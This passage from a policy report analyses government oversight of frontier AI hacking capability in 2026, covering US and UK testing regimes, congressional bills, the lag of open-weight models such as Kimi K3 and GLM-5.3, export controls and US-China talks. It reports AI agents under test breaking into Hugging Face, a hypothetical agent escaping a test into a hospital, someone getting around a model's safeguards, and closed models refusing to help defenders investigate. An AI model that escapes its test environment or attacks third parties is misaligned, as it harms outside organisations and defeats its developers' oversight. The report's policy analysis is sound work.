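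Scott Kupor, one of the task force's leaders, defended the approach to Axios by saying that fixed rules would risk becoming obsolete almost at once. That is plausible given the speed of progress in hacking, but it is a better argument against writing particular tests into law than against letting an agency require tests. Kupor and other officials also think that audits and reports to company boards carry serious consequences under securities law, comparable to those of government oversight. A company that misled its investors about an audit could face legal action, but securities law protects people who buy shares, and Harrow's customers would get nothing from it if an agent stole their bank details.

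The task force also has to settle a dispute within the government. Curi reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, have encouraged some oversight, including the model reviews. Sacks and the Pentagon's Emil Michael worry that oversight could slow development or reduce competition. Michael is a vice chair of the task force, so it could recommend either for or against oversight.

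### Britain's voluntary access

AISI also depends on developers' consent. Levi and colleagues describe its role as voluntary but more firmly established than that of its American counterpart. The institute can publish its findings but can't stop a release.

On 12 October 2026 the British government announced a set of measures against AI risks, none of which binds AI developers. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the government will extend pilots that used frontier AI to find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in its own systems, and AISI is evaluating the latest generation of models. The government has also begun work on how to respond to a major incident involving AI agents, which could spread faster than the emergencies that governments usually plan for.

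The proposals that might become law are at an earlier stage. Ministers will "explore" strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover AI risks to essential services such as hospitals and utilities, including the risk of systems escaping human control. They will also look at how organisations could identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. Even if Parliament adopts all of these proposals, most of the duties might fall on hospitals and utilities rather than on the companies that build the models.

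The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to legislate "wherever necessary". He told developers that they should not release a model if they could not control its risks, but for now this is only a request.

British testing also depends partly on the US government. According to the announcement, AISI's latest evaluations followed work with developers "and the US Government". This partly answers Conner's question about foreign governments, since American reviews evidently don't rule out a British one. But AISI has no legal right to demand a model, and a directive like the one in June, which barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, could shut it out if officials made no exception.

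### Proposals before Congress

The FRONTIER Act, the oldest of three main proposals in Congress, grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages by Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. Bullock called the earlier draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act on 23 July (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026), two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, the bill would let the government suspend a model's development or deployment. It would also override new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier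 models.

Trahan has since revised the bill, and there are now two competing proposals. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, and three House members, one of them a Republican, published a draft of the SAFE AI Act. None of the three has passed. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

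On 16 October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. OpenAI supports the independent audits that the FRONTIER Act would require, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

| | Reviewer | Power to stop a model | State law |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 order | NSA sets the threshold, Commerce manages reviews | None in the order | Not addressed |
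| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Government can block dangerous models | Stronger state laws remain |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | No release without approval | Stronger state laws remain |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce Secretary can block release | Stronger state laws remain |

The proposals also differ in what triggers a review. The June order applies only to models above a secret hacking threshold, and its 30-day period applies only if the developer plans to release the model to partners. The three bills cover advanced AI in general. MONITOR requires review only before release, so a developer could still use an unapproved model in its own laboratory. SAFE requires tests before a company deploys a model internally or externally, so it is the only bill that Hashim and colleagues describe as covering a prototype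 like the one that attacked Hugging Face. This assumes that running a hacking test counts as internal deployment.

The June order is based entirely on the danger of hacking, but the bills are based only partly on it. SAFE would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which closely fits the summer's break-ins. It would also let CAISI limit how fast models' abilities grow and require human oversight of AI research. Those powers are meant to address the fear that AI systems will improve themselves beyond human control. If hacking proved less dangerous than it looks, the June order would lose its purpose, but SAFE's supporters would still have other reasons for their bill.

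MONITOR would give a legal basis to something like the administration's current practice, as Hashim and colleagues observe. It would address Trahan's complaint that there is "no law" behind the government's decisions, and developers could read the rules in advance. FRONTIER places the fewest requirements on developers because it has no binding federal safety standards, so reviewers would have to judge a model without a national standard for what is safe enough.

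One practical argument for SAFE's use of government evaluators comes from the Institute for Security and Technology, which notes that with only about five frontier developers, government assessments could be faster and more independent than those from a private industry built from scratch. Evaluators chosen and paid by developers have a reason to be lenient. But government testers make mistakes too, as AISI's accident in July showed, and evaluators who work inside a company might come to share their colleagues' views.

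SAFE's greatest weakness is that most of its measures would take 18 months to start, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. Over those 18 months, the time horizon for hacking would grow nearly fivefold at AISI's slower estimated rate and about 14-fold at its faster one.

Anthropic's draft drew criticism from safety advocates. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) calls the draft much weaker than FRONTIER and argues that it might make blocking a dangerous model harder than it is today. Hashim also warns that it could prevent stronger rules later, at a time when Congress seems open to them.

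OpenAI's position also suits its interests, since an independent audit can be done without officials choosing its customers one by one. The position still goes further than the September pledges, because the FRONTIER Act would make audits compulsory.

### Delay and warning

Stratfor warns that limits on releasing and exporting American models could slow innovation at home and help Chinese competitors. A fixed 30-day wait for every model would do less harm than it may seem, because it would delay each launch by a month without making launches less frequent. An open-ended wait is worse because customers can't plan around it. When the government restored Mythos 5, Anthropic's customers had already been without Fable 5 for two weeks.

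Delaying a release harms defenders more directly. If downloadable models trail closed ones by four to seven months, as AISI estimates, a 30-day delay takes up 14% to 25% of the time when defenders could use a better model than attackers can download. Defenders without early access lose that time. A large bank may get early access as a trusted partner, but the small firm that wrote Harrow's booking software almost certainly won't.

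A month's warning is also too short for much of the repair work. Even Mozilla, with its large team, needed about two months to fix the flaws Mythos Preview had found in Firefox. A short review mainly gives the developer time to repair weak safeguards and the government time to tell hospitals and utilities what to expect. This has a large benefit when the model is a real step forward, as Astra was, but almost none when it is an ordinary update.

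Officials can greatly reduce delays by screening models first. Suppose they examine 20 models and one of them needs stronger safeguards. If every model waits 30 days, finding that one takes 600 days of delay in total. If a two-day test clears 15 models and only the other five get a full review, the total falls to 190 days (15 × 2 + 5 × 32). However, the quick test could wrongly clear the model that needs stronger safeguards. The June order works roughly this way, since only covered models go on to the 30-day review.

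The government could further reduce the harm from delay by giving the maintainers of important software access during the review. They would get the model up to a month earlier, and their experience with it would help the reviewers. But each additional person with access would increase the risk of a leak, so the group would have to stay small.

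## Downloadable and foreign models

A criminal who wants Harrow Freight's customer records can run a downloaded Chinese model on rented computers instead of using GPT-6 Astra. No American or British rule for OpenAI will apply to him or to the company that made his model. Safeguards on downloaded models are weak because anyone who has the parameters can remove them. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (June 2026) took the Five Eyes warning to mean that governments could no longer keep advanced hacking ability from malicious users, and he agreed.

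This is the strongest practical objection to overseeing the leading developers, and how much it matters depends on how far downloadable models lag behind closed ones. If the lag were years, rules for closed models could protect companies like Harrow for that long. If there were no lag, the rules would do almost nothing to prevent misuse. They could still prevent accidents like the break-ins of summer 2026, which came from tests of leading models and did not depend on what criminals could download.

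### Measuring the lag

To measure the lag, testers give an open-weight model the same tasks as older closed models, find the closed model with the most similar results, and count the months between the two release dates. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) used this method with 70 hacking puzzles and The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated company network. GLM-5.2 comes from the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu).

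| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 7 months |

AISI concluded that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. The last row of the table falls outside the four-to-seven-month range because the headline figure for networks is for GLM-5.2, the stronger model. AISI has less confidence in the network results because it has only a few cyber ranges. It also can't tell whether a model that gets stuck on one lacks hacking skill or has lost track of a long task.

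CAISI, using its own tests, also found GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. *Open-weight models*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, reported in October that the next version, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind on an index that combines several hacking tests. Because the methods differ, the two figures don't show that the lag grew between July and October.

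The lag also depends on the skill. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports Z.ai's own results. On a test of finding flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Claude Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. On ExploitBench, which tests building exploits for known flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. On the related ExploitGym, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks in six hours and Mythos 5 completed 247. An attacker with a downloaded model may therefore find flaws about as well as the best closed models of the summer but succeed less often in exploiting them.

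Public tests may make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared public and private tests of general ability and found that open models were almost twice as far behind on the private ones. If the same applied to hacking, Epoch AI's figure would rise to about a year. AISI's figure is less open to this criticism because AISI keeps its puzzles private. Private tests could also overstate the gap, because some hosting companies run open models badly, which makes the models look weaker.

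In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party said that the assumption of a safe six-month lead "no longer holds" for hacking. Their main evidence is an American developer's finding that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which had appeared five months earlier. Five months is close to six, so the finding does little to show that the lead has shortened. It better supports the committees' doubt that the lead is safe, because Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release, and anyone can now download a model with comparable skill.

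If the lag of four to seven months also applied to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in early September 2026, a downloadable equivalent would appear between January and April 2027. The lag has varied, however, which makes planning harder for officials. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones in general ability by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. AISI also warned that its July estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat the sudden improvement of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

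### The assessment of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its parameters by 27 July. On 23 July the British and American testing bodies published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They had examined the model within a week of its launch and before the promised release of its parameters, without any legal power over Moonshot. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that Moonshot later published the parameters.

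| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best closed American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Well above both |
| ExploitBench tasks in which the model ran code of its choice | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average steps on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten runs, while the strongest closed models had done so in six or seven of ten. AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could autonomously attack small, weakly defended company networks if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

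Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate between 0.3% and 45% at the 95% confidence level, so the test can't show whether it is worse than the first version of Mythos Preview, which finished three times in ten. Measured by first completion, Kimi K3 was about three months behind Mythos Preview. Measured by average steps completed, it was level with Claude Opus 4.6, which had averaged 16, and so about five months behind. The three-month gap may matter more to a company under attack, because an attacker needs only one success. If the true rate is 10%, ten independent attempts have a 65% chance of producing at least one (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

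The testers switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the comparison is with versions that ordinary OpenAI and Anthropic customers cannot use. They ran only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted Kimi K3. The model's overall hacking score is based on ExploitBench alone, so it is uncertain.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Kimi K3 may have done poorly with exploits because it was distilled from a stronger model. A distilled model could learn little about exploits if the stronger model refused to write them. In that case, the safeguards on closed models would also be limiting what downloadable models can do, but the assessment did not test this.

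### What a run costs

Open-weight models are also cheaper to run. AISI estimated that a run on its ranges using the full 100 million tokens costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These estimates use the developers' advertised prices, and other hosts may charge more or less.

For the price of one run with Opus, an attacker could make 71 runs with V4-Pro. The extra runs would help if V4-Pro failed by chance, but much less if it always got stuck at the same step. The savings are more reliable on tasks V4-Pro can already do. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28. An attacker only trying forgotten passwords at thousands of companies like Harrow would have little reason to pay for the best model.

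Running a large model privately is harder. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, note that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and that Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised AI chips to run it. A state can easily afford these chips, but most criminals would have to rent them or pay a hosting company for access to the model.

### The value of six months

AISI estimates that the length of tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, the best closed model can handle tasks about 2.4 times as long as a model six months behind can (2^(6/4.7) ≈ 2.4). If the best closed model could complete tasks that take an expert ten hours, the best downloadable model, with a six-month lag, could complete tasks of about four hours. The factor is 1.8 for a four-month lag and 2.8 for a seven-month lag. At AISI's older estimate of an eight-month doubling time, a six-month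 lag gives a factor of 1.7.

A factor of 2.4 won't protect Harrow, whose network may take only an hour to break into. The more important benefit is that defenders learn what attackers will soon be able to do and can use the better model first to search their own software for vulnerabilities. Whether six months is enough depends on how quickly they act.

| Period | Length |
|---|---|
| Government review under the June 2026 order | Up to 30 days |
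| Mozilla's repair of the Firefox flaws found by Mythos Preview | About 2 months |
| Typical time to patch an exploited flaw, according to Moody's | About 3 months |
| Lag of open-weight models, according to AISI | 4–7 months |

If software makers need two months to repair the flaws and their customers need three more to install the updates, a six-month lag is long enough but a four-month lag is not. The delay from a 30-day review has little value by itself, because the length of tasks models can complete grows by only about 16% in a month at AISI's faster rate.

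A well-staffed organisation with early access can fix many bugs in that time. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined. Few of Harrow's suppliers could fix bugs at that rate.

Publishing a fix also creates a risk, because attackers can work out the flaw from it and attack users who haven't yet updated. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and it built working exploits from eight. From 21 patches for the core of Windows, it built eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Downloadable models can now do this too. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had built exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each, from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The six-month lead offers no protection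 in the days between a fix's publication and its delivery, so a warning from a government review helps only organisations that can install updates fast.

The downside of a review depends partly on how foreign developers make progress. If they rely on distilling American models, a 30-day delay holds them back too, because they can't start copying a new model until they get access to it. If they progress independently, the delay shortens the defenders' lead by a month. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee believe that much of China's apparent progress comes from extraction, which would make the downside smaller than critics of a review suggest. Nobody has published a good estimate of how much of the progress comes from extraction.

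For these reasons, the objection is much stronger against some forms of oversight than others. A licence meant to permanently keep hacking ability from criminals would probably fail within a year. Testing closed models early is still worthwhile, because the results show what abilities anyone may be able to download a few months later.

### Rules for parameters, hosting and chips

Governments could extend their rules to the release of model parameters, the companies that host models, and the chips that developers need. Each measure would affect some attackers but not others.

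| Rule | Could affect | Would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Review before parameters are public | Developers based in the country | Foreign developers and existing copies |
| Duties for hosting companies | Customers who rent access to large models | Hosts abroad, private hardware and small models |
| Export controls on chips | Training of future foreign models | Models already published |

Developers cannot take back a model's parameters once they have published them. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, therefore argues that controls have to apply at points where somebody still has control. In August, Z.ai voluntarily held back GLM-5.3's parameters for two weeks so that vetted security partners could evaluate the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai admitted that it would have no control over how people changed or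 used the model after release.

Restricting publication would also take tools from defenders. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents after American models refused to help. On 24 July, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, Hugging Face and others issued a joint statement arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the leading developers of closed models did not sign and that two of them were arguing the opposite in Washington that week. Both groups had commercial interests, since free models compete with closed ones and increase demand for chips and hosting.

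Rules for hosting companies are more promising as long as the best open models need dozens of chips to run. A host can verify its customers, keep logs and limit how fast they use a model, much as OpenAI does. An association of start-ups suggested such safeguards in July as an alternative to restricting publication. But smaller models catch up quickly. Z.ai has also published GLM-5.3 Flash, which has 320 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as Kimi K3. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the general performance of the frontier within a year. So hosting rules might keep a given level of ability off home computers for about a year.

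Chip controls work more slowly. On 15 November 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule against using data centres in third countries to get round US limits on advanced chips (BIS 2026). *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson 2026) reports that the rule restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under an arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips for months, while an attack may need only a few dozen for a day. The rule could therefore lengthen the lag, but it can't take away models that people already have.

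Z.ai's record is a reason to expect only modest results from export restrictions. The company is on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology, yet it produced what the US standards agency NIST called the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that, as of October, the US government had not added other Chinese developers to the list over distillation. It was relying more on procurement bans and on companies' technical defences. A procurement ban can keep government offices from using a Chinese model, but it doesn't stop criminals from using the same model to attack those offices.

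### Export controls on frontier models

The United States has also tried to control who may use its own models. In January 2025, the Biden administration placed the parameters of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time. The rule set a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, gave 18 close allies preferential treatment, and excluded open-weight models. The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025, before its main requirements took effect.

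According to the legal commentary that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, the June 2026 directive that led Anthropic to take Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline was the first use of export controls against access to a running model; earlier controls had covered shipments of chips or transfers of parameters. Officials reportedly acted because somebody had found a way around the models' safeguards. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning, and most had no claim for compensation. International access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July with tighter safeguards, 19 days after the directive.

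Such a control can stop a foreign customer from using an American company's servers and may slow distillation, but it has no effect on Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3. It is also hard to enforce against people who hide their nationality. According to the two House committees, Chinese developers have used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers.

Allies could therefore be worse off than attackers. If Washington cut off a British hospital's access to Mythos 5, the criminals attacking it could carry on with a downloaded model. Woodward and Rogoyski advise such countries to use at least two suppliers, preferably from different countries, and to keep an open-weight model on their own computers as a fallback. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so a control meant to protect American security gives allies a reason to depend on China. Woodward and Rogoyski also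 cite France's president, who publicly objected that Europe could not rely on a model that another country could cut off overnight.

The two researchers compare this to satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny GPS to others, and Europe, though an ally, built its own system, Galileo. They accept that software controls tend to fail eventually, as American limits on encryption exports did in the 1990s, but point out that a country shut out for months still suffers real harm. Their evidence for how allies respond to losing access to an AI model comes from one episode of less than three weeks, so the long-term effect is uncertain. Their remedies would require little of Washington. They want it to publish the criteria for a restriction and to exempt allied cyber agencies and operators of essential services.

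### Talks between the United States and China

An agreement between Washington and Beijing could cover developers that neither government can regulate alone. At their summit in Washington in September 2026, the two countries set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses President Trump's term, "super intelligence". The two governments planned their next exchange for November. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI.

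The channel could be valuable after an accident. If an agent escaped from an American test and broke into a Chinese hospital, US officials could explain what had happened before Chinese officials treated it as a deliberate attack. But they could do this only if they knew about the escape. OpenAI learned of its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack a week after the attack ended, and no federal law required it to tell the government. A domestic duty to report incidents would therefore make the channel more useful.

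Neither the dialogue nor the channel limits what developers may build or publish. A treaty that did would be difficult to verify, because inspectors can find a large data centre but can't count copies of a file. A limit on future releases would also leave Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 in circulation, and developers and hosts in countries outside the treaty could continue to release and serve models.

China has its own reasons to be careful, because attackers can use a Chinese model against Chinese companies. The House Homeland Security Committee says Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. If it did, the lag for downloadable models might grow even without a treaty. Allied governments that had chosen Chinese models as a fallback against American controls would lose access to new versions, though they could keep running the copies they had saved.
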